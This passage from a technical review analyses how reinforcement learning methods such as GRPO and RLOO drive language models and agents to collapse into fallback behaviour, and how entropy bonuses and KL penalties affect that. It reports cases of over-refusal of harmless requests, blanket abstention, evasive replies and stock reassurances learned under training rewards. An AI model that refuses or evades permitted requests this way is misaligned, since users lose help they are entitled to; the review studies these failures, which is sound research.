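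*What Is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that in groups of two, normalized rewards amount to pairwise comparisons, in which the better response gets 1 and the worse one −1, whatever the gap between their rewards. An attempt paired with an abstention wins if it is correct, which happens with probability $q$, so the push towards answering is proportional to $2q-1$ at every answer rate, not only when attempts are rare. A developer who uses groups of two with an error penalty therefore trains the model to answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, however large the penalty.

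## Documented collapses in language models and agents

Language models learned to give evasive answers before GRPO existed. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) describes an early case. Crowdworkers either asked a model for help and picked the better of two replies, or tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one. The researchers trained a preference model on both sets of choices, then used PPO to train the assistant to produce replies that the preference model scored higher.

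Many early assistants gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, for example by recommending therapy to users who expressed mild displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A model can earn a very good harmlessness score just by declining, which is easy to learn, while answering helpfully takes skill. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts eased the problem.

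Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reports that the finished assistant was still evasive, and that one objectionable question could make it evasive for the rest of the conversation. The researchers attributed this to crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. They replaced the crowdworkers' harmlessness labels with an AI model's judgements based on written principles, and explicitly discouraged evasion. When they trained too long on the new reward, the model began adding stock reassurances to most of its replies to harmful prompts, telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

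PPO doesn't compare responses within a group, so group-relative advantages and group normalization can't have caused these failures. A reward that consistently favours a stock reply appears to be enough to cause them. However, neither paper isolated the cause in a controlled experiment, and the models were still far from refusing every request.

### Temporary and lasting abstention on logic puzzles

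In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) studied abstention with exact rewards. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The model had to work out who was which or reply "I don't know". They used Dr. GRPO with groups of eight and no KL anchor. The reward was the usual 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and $-\lambda$ for an error, with $\lambda$ ranging from 0 to 20. A response that broke the required format or ran past 4,096 tokens received half the error penalty.

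At penalties of 1, 2 and 5, the model learned to abstain selectively, declining 5 to 10 percent of the easy puzzles and 60 to 95 percent of the hard ones. Easy puzzles made up two thirds of the set. At a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles jumped to 97 percent around step 80, then fell to 10 percent by step 300. Abstention on hard puzzles stayed above 95 percent.

Two calculations from the reported figures suggest why the trouble began at a penalty between 5 and 10. The model trained without a penalty got about 84 percent of puzzles right and 16 percent wrong, so answering every puzzle would have earned an average reward of zero at a penalty of about 5.2. Before training, the model also exceeded the length limit on about a quarter of the easy puzzles, which drew half the penalty for a wrong answer. Even if it had solved all the others, its average reward for attempting them would have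 been $0.75-0.25\times5=-0.5$ at a penalty of 10, compared with $+0.125$ at a penalty of 5. Abstaining may therefore have been the better choice even on easy puzzles until the model learned to write shorter solutions. Mohamadi's team didn't vary the length penalty separately, so this explanation is untested.

This recovery fits the earlier account of when recovery is possible. At an abstention rate of 97 percent, about 22 percent of groups of eight would contain at least one attempt, if attempts are spread evenly. Each update used 256 puzzles, so about 37 groups of easy puzzles would have given the model something to learn from. Attempts were far rarer in Che and colleagues' collapsed runs.

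The evidence for a lasting collapse at a penalty of 20 is less clear. Mohamadi and colleagues write in their results that the model trained at this penalty collapsed to universal abstention, but they describe only lower coverage in the caption to their training curves. If the model did abstain on every puzzle, it collapsed in the strict sense, because universal abstention earns nothing, while the model trained at a penalty of 10 would have earned 0.559 per puzzle at a penalty of 20.

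On competition mathematics, the same method didn't produce blanket abstention. Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, was trained with a penalty of 10 for each wrong answer. It abstained on 34 percent of problems, got 63 percent right and got 3 percent wrong. When trained without a penalty, it got 88 percent right and 11 percent wrong. Scored with a penalty of 10, the first version averages 0.35 per problem and the second averages -0.26, so abstaining more raised the score. But the experimenters chose the checkpoint with the highest validation reward, which would have hidden a later collapse.

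### How much to pay for abstaining

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the reward for abstaining while keeping the rewards for right and wrong answers at 1 and −1. They trained two small open models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, using GRPO with a group size of eight. An abstention reward of $r$ is equivalent to an error penalty of $\lambda=(1+r)/(1-r)$.

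| Reward for abstaining | Equivalent $\lambda$ | Abstentions, Granite-3.3-2B | Abstentions, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.6 | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 1 | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 1.86 | 100% | 41% |

The paper recommends abstention rewards between about −0.25 and 0.3. The useful range was much narrower for Granite, the smaller model, because its abstentions went from rare to dominant as the reward rose from −0.25 to 0.

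The models' starting accuracy explains the difference. When it had to answer, Granite was right on 46.8 percent of the questions, so answering all of them would have given an average reward of −0.064. That is below the reward for abstaining in the last two rows of the table and above it in the first two. Qwen was right on 67.5 percent, which would have given an average of 0.35, above the reward for abstaining in every row. In all eight runs, abstention took over only where answering every question would have given a lower average reward than abstaining on every question.

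Granite's 100 percent abstention nevertheless gave it close to the highest reward it could get. When the reward for abstaining was 0, the model answered about a fifth of the questions, getting 15 percent of the whole set right and 6 percent wrong. Answering the same questions when the reward for abstaining was 0.3 would have raised its average reward from 0.30 to about 0.33, a difference that could easily be chance in a test set of only about 100 questions.

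The paper also shows how much the starting policy matters. On competition mathematics, Granite initially abstained on 0.03 percent of problems. Reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.25 raised its accuracy to 66 percent, and the model stopped abstaining entirely. Abstentions were so rare at the start that training had almost none to reinforce.

Jha's team also ran versions with a supervised warm-up, which trained the model to say "I don't know" on questions it had previously got wrong. With the same abstention reward, the model ended up abstaining on 81 percent of the mathematics problems and solving 9 percent. Its average reward was about −0.22, compared with 0.32 without the warm-up.

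The warm-up had probably also damaged the model's mathematical ability, so the collapse may be less severe than it looks. In a run where abstaining earned a reward of −0.95, the warmed-up model answered almost every problem but was right on only 27 percent of its answers, down from about half before the warm-up. With an abstention reward of −0.25, answering is worthwhile only if the model has more than a 37.5 percent chance of being right, so much of the later abstention may have been justified for the damaged model. Forcing the model to answer every problem before and after the warm-up would have separated the loss of ability from the collapse.

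Granite also broke the pattern in the table after a warm-up of this kind. It abstained on only 5 percent of the medical questions, even when abstaining earned 0.1 and answering earned slightly less than zero. Jha and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that the reward and the starting policy affect abstention, but no reliable way to predict the final abstention rate.

### A safe square, abstention and an unfinished game

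Arora and colleagues show most directly that standard GRPO can collapse to a fallback. They built a maze in which an agent can try to reach a goal or take an always-clear passage to a safe square. Reaching the goal earns 1, the safe square earns an intermediate reward, and hitting a wall or running out of time earns 0. Every goal is reachable within the 50-step limit.

The agent was a small image-processing network with 4 million parameters, not a language model. The experimenters trained it briefly on examples of both behaviours, then set the reward for the safe square at 0.4. Within a few updates of either GRPO or RLOO, the agent went to the safe square every time.

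Further runs with RLOO showed how narrow the useful range of rewards was:

| Reward for the safe square | Outcome with RLOO |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | The agent stops using the safe square and makes many errors |
| 0.2 | It sometimes reaches the goal, but stops improving and mostly falls back |
| 0.3 and above | It always goes to the safe square |

The agent's initial success rate was close to 0.2, so when the safe square's reward was 0.3 or higher, choosing it gave more reward on average from the start. Training moved toward the safe square, as this comparison predicts, and the agent stopped trying to reach the goal before it could learn to do so more reliably. Bottman and Oblomkov described the same competition between improvement through practice and crowding out by the safe option, but practice could have helped much more here.

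Like a model giving a stock refusal, the agent can fall back in much the same way whatever the maze looks like, but the experiment can't show how readily refusals would spread between topics.

The team found similar collapses in language models, this time only with RLOO. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems and gave a reward of 0.4 for abstaining, which is equivalent to an error penalty of two thirds. The model learned to abstain on every training problem. When trained with the same rewards but a different objective, it solved 21 percent, abstained on 58 percent and got the rest wrong.

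The second model's average reward was $0.21+0.4\times0.58\approx0.44$, only slightly more than the 0.40 from abstaining on everything. Blanket abstention earns less, so it counts as a collapse, but the drop would hardly have been visible on the reward curve. Users would have lost much more, because the collapsed model solved nothing.

The gap was wider in Minesweeper, where a language model must uncover every safe square without hitting a mine. Clearing the board earned 1, avoiding mines without finishing earned 0.5, and hitting a mine earned 0. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with RLOO learned to avoid mines but never finished a board. With the same rewards, the model trained on the alternative objective cleared 77.4 percent of the boards and hit a mine on 6 percent. That model averaged about 0.86 per game, compared with 0.5 for the collapsed model.

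The Minesweeper result is strong evidence that the reward alone didn't make falling back the best policy. It doesn't show which feature of RLOO caused the failure, because the alternative objective changes the weight on every outcome. It also doesn't show that group normalization was responsible, because RLOO doesn't use it.

Abstention also disappeared when the same researchers set its reward at a fraction of the model's current success rate on the mathematics problems, so that the incentive would adapt during training. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, abstention fell below 0.5 percent around step 260. In a 4-billion-parameter model, it rose to about 30 percent and then fell below 0.5 percent around step 850. By the end, the larger model was getting about 57 percent of its training problems wrong.

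### Abstention that stayed selective

Other training runs have reduced errors without ending in blanket refusal. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a collection of factual questions, and supplied documents that might contain the answers. They used GRPO with its usual division by the standard deviation, a KL anchor and rewards of 1, 0 and −1.

Wrong answers fell from 43.5 to 19.4 percent, correct answers rose from 48.8 to 56.6 percent, and abstentions rose from about 8 to 24 percent. The model abstained on only 2.7 percent of the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K, which were not part of its training, and was slightly more accurate on them than before. A version that received a reward of −1 for both abstentions and errors soon stopped abstaining almost entirely.

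Without the documents, abstention was far more common. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on about 66 percent of the CRAG questions and 91 percent of those in MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps of reasoning. Most of the abstention on MuSiQue was probably justified rather than a sign of collapse, because the model had been right on only 8 percent of those questions before training, and these rewards make answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 50 percent. But abstaining also reduced correct answers on CRAG from 30.6 to 24.9 percent.

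When the team raised the reward for abstaining to 0.5, Llama still abstained on only 34 percent of the questions, which is hard to reconcile with the pattern in the medical runs. Its average reward was about 0.516, just above the 0.5 it would have earned by abstaining on everything. The version trained without credit for abstaining would have earned only about 0.21 by answering everything. With abstaining worth so much more than answering, one would have expected abstention to take over, as it did with Granite at a reward of 0.3.

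Group normalization may explain part of the difference, because it favours rare attempts that succeed more than half the time. Before training, Llama was right on slightly more than half of the questions it answered, and Granite on slightly less than half. But Qwen without documents was right on well under half and still kept answering a third of the CRAG questions. The KL anchor, model size and the model's ability to recognize what it knows could all have contributed, and no experiment separates their effects.

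In this study, supervised training came closest to producing blanket refusal. For comparison, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a model to answer "I don't know" to factual questions from CRAG that it had failed in all 256 samples. This training also taught the model to refuse arithmetic problems. On GSM8K, it abstained 91.3 percent of the time, and its accuracy fell from 83 to 2.4 percent.

### Reinforcement learning that erodes refusal

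Reinforcement learning can make models refuse less often, even when refusing is the right response, if refusals earn no reward. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used PPO to train four models on competition mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. They then tested the models on problems with no answer, many of which lacked a necessary fact. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30 percent of the unanswerable word problems in one test set before training and 8 percent after. Refusal rates fell similarly in the other models.

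The team then replaced 10 percent of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave a reward of 1 for refusing them. The same model now refused 85 percent of the unanswerable word problems, while its accuracy on GSM8K was 85 percent instead of 90.

They also tried a mixture in which half the problems were unanswerable. Refusing every problem would then have earned an average reward of 0.5. Answering every problem would have earned less, because only a perfect solver could reach 0.5 that way. Yet average accuracy on answerable problems fell only from about 55 to 45 percent in Qwen2.5-7B and from 36 to 25 percent in Llama 3.1 8B. The models had learned to distinguish the two kinds of problem reasonably well. They can probably recognize a missing fact more easily than a problem that is too hard for them.

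Shi and colleagues found that refusal also spread to another subject. After training on mathematics alone, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99 percent of a set of unanswerable factual questions. They interpret this as the model better recognizing what it doesn't know. But they tested answerable questions only in mathematics, so they could not have detected whether the model had also begun to refuse answerable factual questions.

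### Over-refusal after safety training

Safety training is the most direct test of whether group-relative learning makes models refuse harmless requests. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* compares four open reasoning models before and after training with plain GRPO. It measures over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts, such as how to "kill" a computer process, that resemble dangerous ones. It also measures how often the models respond harmfully to HarmBench, a set of dangerous requests.

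| Model | Over-refusal before | After GRPO | After supervised refusal training | Harmful responses on HarmBench, before and after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 0.8% | 32.0% | 38% → 33% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.4% | 2.0% | 37.6% | 35% → 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 1.2% | 6.4% | 43.6% | 57% → 32% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.4% | 25.6% | 50.0% | 52% → 19% |

Over-refusal rose most in the models whose harmful responses fell most. Four models are too few to establish a general relationship, but this order would be expected if the same change made the models more likely to refuse both harmful and harmless requests. Even the worst result was far from total refusal, and supervised training on direct refusals caused more over-refusal in every model.

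GRPO more often failed by leaving unsafe behaviour in place. Half the groups of eight responses to harmful prompts contained only unsafe responses, so they gave no training signal. On one set of dangerous requests, Qwen3-4B's rate of harmful responses rose from 8 to 32 percent after GRPO.

Tests on Qwen3-8B suggest that over-refusal depends partly on which responses are rewarded. When the researchers strengthened the safety training by adding safe example responses and keeping only the most informative samples, over-refusal reached 14.4 percent. It fell to 1.2 percent when they also rewarded useful replies to harmless prompts and applied a KL anchor to those prompts. With only one of these two protections, it was 6.6 or 7.8 percent, depending on which they used.

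These comparisons support the idea that stronger safety training causes over-refusal when helpfulness has too little protection. They don't test the role of group normalization, because they don't include a mean-only version of GRPO. The plain GRPO results also can't explain why the model based on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B was so much more susceptible than the others.

### Evidence from deployed models

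*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is the clearest report of the problem in a deployed model trained with GRPO. It describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose training included a later stage with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. The finished model scored 63.7 percent on a Chinese test of short factual questions, below the 68.0 percent of the company's earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. The paper attributes the lower score mainly to refusals after the safety training, and reports that accuracy would have exceeded 70 percent without that training.

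DeepSeek traced the lost correct answers to a training stage that used GRPO, but not specifically to the comparison of responses within groups. A different algorithm with the same safety reward might have had the same effect. DeepSeek may also have intended some of the refusals, but the paper doesn't list the questions the model declined. The loss was limited to several percentage points, so it wasn't a collapse to blanket refusal.

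Other tests of deployed models found too little abstention. Mohamadi's team gave 11 widely used models of 2025 the option to answer "I don't know" and told them the penalty for a wrong answer. On 1,273 medical questions, no model abstained, even when the penalty was 100. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o raised its abstention rate from 5 to 21 percent at the highest penalty, but most models still rarely abstained. These results concern uncertainty about facts, so a model that rarely answers "I don't know" could still refuse too many requests that look dangerous.

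System cards, the documents in which developers report safety tests of new models, could help settle the question if they gave over-refusal rates before and after reinforcement learning and named the algorithm and reward. To show that the group comparison itself contributed, a developer would also have to repeat the training with the same reward and an algorithm that doesn't use group comparisons, such as PPO.

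### The cases ranked by evidence

The table orders the cases roughly from strongest to weakest evidence about their cause. It includes the collapse on factual questions, the agents that became predictable and the fixed 50 percent prediction described earlier.

| Case | Algorithm | Safe response and outcome | Evidence about the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Che and colleagues, factual questions | RLOO | Abstention; answer rate on easy questions near zero | Strong: removing the hard questions' reward signal prevented it in three seeds |
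| Wang, household agent | GRPO | Predictable behaviour; almost no completed tasks | Strong: removing either the prediction reward or the division prevented it, though most conditions had one seed |
| Bottman and Oblomkov, logic problems | Mean-only | Unsupported claim; honest verdicts disappeared below the payoff threshold | Strong: a lottery control separated payoffs from practice |
| Arora and colleagues, Minesweeper and mathematics | RLOO | Unfinished game or abstention; 100% fallback | Moderate: another objective avoided it with the same rewards |
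| Arora and colleagues, maze | GRPO and RLOO | Safe square; 100% fallback | Moderate: the outcome changed with the fallback reward |
| Zhu and colleagues, human choices | GRPO | Prediction of 50% on every problem | Moderate: removing the division prevented it, but the paper gives no figures for the collapsed run |
| Jha and colleagues, medical questions | GRPO | Abstention; 100% in one model | Moderate: the outcome changed with the abstention reward, but the test set was small |
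| Mohamadi and colleagues, logic puzzles | Dr. GRPO | Abstention; temporary at a penalty of 10, reportedly universal at 20 | Limited: a penalty sweep, with conflicting descriptions of the harshest setting |
| *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* | GRPO | Refusal; 25.6% over-refusal in the worst of four models | Limited: comparisons before and after training, with no test of group normalization |
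| DeepSeek-R1, deployed model | GRPO | Refusal of some factual questions | Limited: the developer's attribution to safety training |
| Anthropic's early assistants | PPO | Evasive replies to sensitive prompts | Limited: the researchers' explanation, without a controlled test |

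## Do entropy bonuses and KL penalties prevent collapse?

An entropy bonus keeps the answer rate above zero, but the rate still settles too low to be useful unless the bonus is large compared with the payoff gap. The usual KL penalty has the same weakness.

### Where an entropy bonus balances the reward

Take one prompt with answer rate $x$, log-odds $z$ and payoff gap $\Delta$. The entropy of the choice between attempting and the safe response is $-x\log x-(1-x)\log(1-x)$, and its derivative with respect to $x$ is $\log\frac{1-x}{x}=-z$. A bonus of weight $\tau$ therefore turns the ordinary gradient into

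$$\dot z=x(1-x)\,(\Delta-\tau z).$$

The log-odds settle where the bracket is zero, at $z^*=\Delta/\tau$. If attempting earns 0.5 less than the safe response and $\tau=0.1$, then $z^*=-5$ and the answer rate settles at 0.7 percent. At $\tau=0.01$ the rate is about $2\times10^{-22}$, which is effectively zero. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* derives the same balance for any pair of responses under the replicator equation, where $\dot z=\Delta-\tau z$. The learning rule therefore affects only how fast the policy reaches this balance.

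In this example, keeping the answer rate at 10 percent requires a bonus weight of 0.23, nearly half the payoff gap. But the bonus applies to every prompt, so at that weight the model answers only 61 percent of the time when answering is worth 0.1 more than refusing.

In the earlier mixture of easy and hard questions, answering loses 2.355 on average. If one shared bias controls whether the policy answers each question, an entropy bonus with weight 0.1 leaves an answer rate of about $6\times10^{-11}$. Keeping the rate at 1 percent requires a weight of 0.51. At that weight, a policy equally likely to answer or refuse receives a bonus of 0.36 per question, more than twice the 0.145 that the best policy receives from the task.

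A language model's entropy also includes its choice of words. If attempts have entropy $H_A$ and safe responses have entropy $H_S$, the full entropy is the entropy of the choice between them plus $xH_A+(1-x)H_S$, and the balance point moves to $\Delta/\tau+H_A-H_S$. The bonus then favors long, varied solutions whether or not they are correct. Averaging the entropy over tokens removes most of this advantage, but a model can then increase its bonus by varying the wording of its refusals.

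### Forward and reverse KL

Near blanket refusal, the entropy bonus and the usual KL anchor both lose their effect on the policy. Che and colleagues prove that this happens to any bonus or penalty whose derivative with respect to $x$ grows more slowly than $1/x$. A KL anchor of weight $\beta$ balances the reward at $z_0+\Delta/\beta$, which differs from the entropy bonus's balance point only by the starting log-odds $z_0$.

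The reverse KL divergence swaps the two policies:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The penalty $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\pi_\theta$ is the current policy, grows without limit as the policy stops giving responses that the starting model gave. For the two-way choice, its pull on the log-odds of answering is $\beta(x_0-x)$, where $x_0$ is the starting answer rate and $x$ is the current one. This pull is still $\beta x_0$ when $x$ reaches zero. Minimizing this penalty amounts to supervised training on the starting model's own responses, so it works even if the current policy never samples an attempt.

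When answering loses reward, the pull balances the reward at roughly

$$x\approx\frac{\beta x_0}{|\Delta|},$$

a floor proportional to the anchor's weight. The table gives the balance points for a payoff gap of −0.5 and a model that starts out answering 88 percent of the time.

| Weight | Entropy bonus | Usual KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 4.7% | 17% |
| 0.05 | 0.005% | 0.03% | 8.7% |
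| 0.01 | effectively 0 | effectively 0 | 1.8% |
| 0.001 | effectively 0 | effectively 0 | 0.2% |

The floor also applies to questions that the model should refuse, where it lowers the expected reward by about $x|\Delta|\approx\beta x_0$ per question, whatever the error penalty. This reduction is about 0.009 at a weight of 0.01 and about 0.09 at a weight of 0.1. Because four fifths of the mixture's questions are hard, the total reduction at a weight of 0.1 is about half of the best policy's expected reward.

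Average reward understates the problem for dangerous requests. If the starting model complied with 88 percent of them, it would still comply with 1.8 percent after training, as the table shows. Always choosing the more likely option would remove those responses, but also every answer to an easy question whose answer rate is below one half. The floor is therefore mainly useful during training, where it keeps some attempts in the samples. Che and colleagues derived the floor mathematically, and their language-model runs used the usual direction of the KL penalty.

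They also calculated how large the weight on the usual KL penalty must be to keep blanket abstention from outscoring the starting policy once the penalty is subtracted. In a model fitted to public leaderboard scores, the weight had to exceed 0.116 if the policy started by answering 88 percent of questions, and 0.041 if it started by answering 99.9 percent. They give 0.001 to 0.05 as the typical range for this weight.

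Penalizing the squared distance of the weights from their starting values works better than a KL penalty, because its pull doesn't fade as the answer rate falls. In simulations with an error penalty of 4.5, the model still answered 23 percent of questions when its internal evidence was of medium quality and 47 percent when it was strong, close to the best possible rates of 26 and 47 percent. With weak evidence it answered none, although the best policy would have answered 3.5 percent. Theoretical work that uses this simpler penalty in place of the KL penalty will therefore underestimate the risk of collapse.

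### An entropy bonus in the maze

Arora and colleagues varied the weight of the entropy bonus in their maze, with the reward for the safe square fixed at 0.4. In every run, the agent stopped reaching the goal within a few updates. With GRPO, it always went to the safe square. With RLOO, it did the same at weights up to 0.3, but at a weight of 1 every attempt ended in an error.

Arora and colleagues attribute these failures to the vanishing gradient. That explanation fits the runs that ended at the safe square better than the run that ended in errors. The agent started with a success rate near 0.2, so the payoff gap was about −0.2. With that gap, a bonus of 0.3 on the choice of destination alone would have kept the agent heading for the goal about a third of the time. But the bonus applied to each move, and an agent that moves at random hits walls, which probably explains the errors at the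 highest weight.

Token-level entropy bonuses cause a similar problem in reasoning models. The first few tokens may determine whether a model attempts a problem, but the bonus adds randomness to the whole solution. If it gives each of 500 tokens a 0.1 percent chance of spoiling the answer, about 39 percent of solutions fail. The bonus then lowers the average reward for attempting problems, although it was meant to keep the model attempting them.

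### Three regimes when samples reward agreement

Hwang and Hwang give the most exact account of how much exploration it takes to prevent collapse, but their account covers training that rewards agreement between samples. They count any term that keeps the policy spread over many answers as exploration.

One such term pulls the policy towards equal probabilities for all $n$ answers, with strength $c$. If the reward is the probability that another sample agrees, there are three regimes:

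| Strength | With ten answers | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Below $1/n$ | Below 0.10 | One answer dominates |
| Between the two thresholds | 0.10 to 0.28 | Either, depending on the start |
| Above $n/(4(n-1))$ | Above 0.28 | All answers equally likely |

In the middle regime, preventing collapse takes less strength early on. If one of the ten answers starts with 15 percent of the probability and the rest are equally common, a strength of 0.14 stops it from taking over. The required strength rises to 0.23 at 30 percent and to more than 0.28 once the answer holds half the probability.

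Raising the sampling temperature doesn't add exploration in this model. If training also computes probabilities at the higher temperature, the policy follows the same path at a different speed. In one simulation, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 shortened the time to collapse from 950 steps to 100, with collapse measured at a temperature of 1 in both cases.

### A bonus for rare answers

A more practical form of exploration pays each sample $-c\log(N/G)$, where $N$ is the number of samples in the group that give the same answer. Suppose that $G-1$ samples agree and one differs, and that only the majority earns a reward of 1. With the bonus, the lone sample's total exceeds that of the others by

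$$c\log G-\left(1+c\log\frac{G}{G-1}\right)=c\log(G-1)-1.$$

Training therefore reinforces the lone answer only if $c>1/\log(G-1)$. Dividing the combined reward by the group's standard deviation doesn't change the sign, so the threshold stays the same.

If the developer adds the bonus after the division, it has to compete with a reward advantage that the division has already enlarged. The required coefficient is then 2.3 to 3.2 times as large for a policy that still gives varied answers, and up to eight times as large for one that has nearly collapsed. For free-form answers, Hwang and Hwang calculate:

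| Group size | Before the division | After it, varied policy | After it, nearly collapsed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.51 | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| 16 | 0.37 | 0.94 | 1.53 |
| 32 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.67 |
| 64 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 1.95 |

They tested the thresholds on 64 multiple-choice questions, each with ten options, which Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct answered with a single letter. For each group size and each placement of the bonus, they ran two seeds with the coefficient at 0.8 times the predicted threshold and two at about 1.2 times. All the runs below the threshold collapsed, and none of those above it did. When the bonus was added after the division, coefficients that kept a fresh model from collapsing did not restore one that had already collapsed.

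In a harder test, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B wrote full solutions to 128 competition problems from MATH-500. Hwang and Hwang chose the problems so that the model's most common answer was initially wrong on about half. They trained the model for 200 steps with groups of eight. In the table, pass@1 is the chance that one sample is right, and pass@32 is the chance that at least one of 32 is.

| Run | Problems with one dominant answer | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
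|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0% | 35.4% | 81.6% |
| No bonus (6 seeds) | 73% | 48.1% | 56.1% |
| Bonus of 0.6 before the division (6 seeds) | 0.6% | 36.5% | 71.0% |
| Bonus of 0.6 after the division (5 seeds) | 72% | 48.7% | 57.2% |

Whether the policy collapsed depended on where the same bonus was placed. Preventing collapse kept more correct answers among the samples but eliminated almost all of the gain in pass@1. Without the bonus, the model put nearly all its probability on its most likely answer, which was right about half the time. The bonus held that answer's share at 56 to 67 percent, so many samples were less likely answers. The bonus did help when a separate reward model picked the best of 32 samples, with accuracy of 56.9 percent compared with 52.6 percent without it. The model before training did better than either, at 60.3 percent.

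Stronger entropy bonuses did more damage. With the bonus set to 0.8 before the division, one of the three runs stopped using the required answer format, and the other two averaged 24 percent pass@1.

### What carries over to refusal

The three regimes depend on a reward that grows as an answer becomes more common. A refusal with a fixed payoff has no such feedback, so for each entropy weight the policy settles at the same balance point wherever it starts. A middle regime can return if attempts improve with practice.

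The arithmetic for a lone sample still applies when a bonus for rare answers is added to the reward before dividing by the group's standard deviation. In a group of one attempt and seven refusals, a wrong attempt earns $-\lambda$ but scores above the refusals if the bonus coefficient $c$ exceeds $\lambda/\log 7$, which is 2.3 for an error penalty of 4.5. Below this threshold, the bonus doesn't change the advantages in this group, which are +2.65 for a right attempt and −2.65 for a wrong one. Above it, both get +2.65, so training encourages rare attempts whether they are right or wrong.

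With mean-only advantages, the same bonus has a gradual effect. It adds $c\log7$ to the lone attempt's payoff gap, so a coefficient of 0.5 lowers the attempt's break-even chance of success from 82 to 64 percent. This can preserve attempts on questions slightly below Chow's threshold without rewarding hopeless guesses.

The multiple-choice test also produced something close to a blanket default. In nine of ten collapsed runs with the agreement reward and unnormalized advantages, the model came to favour the same letter on every question. Shared weights can explain this, but Hwang and Hwang's equations cannot because they treat each question separately.

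Exploration that treats all answers alike preserves their order of probability, so it cannot make a correct answer overtake a more common wrong one. This limitation matters less for refusal. When a checker has the correct answer to compare against, the reward can make that answer the most common, provided exploration keeps it in the samples.

### When every response in the group is unsafe

An entropy bonus continues to act on homogeneous groups. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* shows what this can do to harmful prompts. Suppose that every response the model can realistically reach is unsafe and earns the same reward. Only the KL anchor and the entropy bonus are left, and together they lead to

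$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\beta}{\beta+\tau}.$$

Since $\alpha$ is less than 1, the result is flatter than the reference policy. If the two weights are equal and the reference policy gives three unsafe responses probabilities of 80, 15 and 5 percent, their new probabilities are about 59, 26 and 15 percent. The responses become more varied but no safer. In the paper's GRPO runs, unsafe responses to difficult prompts stayed common and grew more diverse in meaning. This fits the theorem, but the paper's comparisons vary other parts of the training, so they don't isolate the effect of the entropy bonus.

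This result depends heavily on the assumption that no safe response is within reach. If the reference gives a safe response 0.1 percent of the time, the same formula with equal weights raises its share to about 3 percent. Around a fifth of groups of eight would then contain one, and the reward could start to favour it. Attempts could recover in the same way after a collapse to refusal, although saturation makes the flattening very slow.

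### Diversity among correct answers

Some methods avoid the loss of accuracy in the MATH-500 test by rewarding variety only among correct solutions. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *G2RPO*, address the winner-takes-all effect among correct approaches. Their method groups a prompt's correct samples by similarity of meaning. If there are $K$ approaches and approach $j$ has a share $y_j$ of the correct samples, each of its samples gets an extra advantage of

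$$\lambda_G\left(\frac{1}{Ky_j}-1\right),$$

where $\lambda_G$ sets the strength. With two approaches at 75 and 25 percent and a strength of 1.5, the common one gets −0.5 and the rare one +1.5.

On two sets of competition problems, models of 7 and 14 billion parameters trained this way scored 1.4 to 7.9 percentage points higher on pass@1 than the same models trained with standard GRPO. In the larger model, the average number of distinct correct approaches per prompt rose from 3.4 to 10.3, while under GRPO it fell to 1.5.

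The method doesn't prevent collapse to abstention, because it adds nothing to a group without a correct sample. It could help in the earlier example of a borderline request, where a stock refusal and ten ways of helping all earn full reward. The refusal makes up a third of the acceptable responses, and each way of helping makes up a fifteenth. At a strength of 1.5, the refusal would get an extra advantage of −1.09 and each helpful response +0.55, which would counteract the refusal's larger share. Rad and colleagues tested the method only on mathematics.

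### When exploration helps

Exploration is most useful when more attempts would raise the expected reward for answering above the reward for refusing. In the mixture of easy and hard questions, an entropy weight of 0.51 keeps the answer rate at 1 percent while a single bias sets the rate for all questions. If those few attempts teach the model to tell easy questions from hard ones, the same weight leaves it answering 80 percent of the easy questions and 0.2 percent of the hard ones. These figures come from a calculation, not an experiment, and the result depends on the model learning the distinction from very few attempts.

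When attempts improve with practice, an entropy bonus can help or hurt. In the earlier practice example, where the safe response earns a reward of 0.7, a run that starts at an answer rate of 75 percent without a bonus ends with the model always attempting. A bonus of 0.05 raises the tipping point from 67 to about 77 percent, so the same run ends at an answer rate of 0.03 percent. The bonus pulls the policy towards an answer rate of 50 percent, which is below the tipping point in this example.

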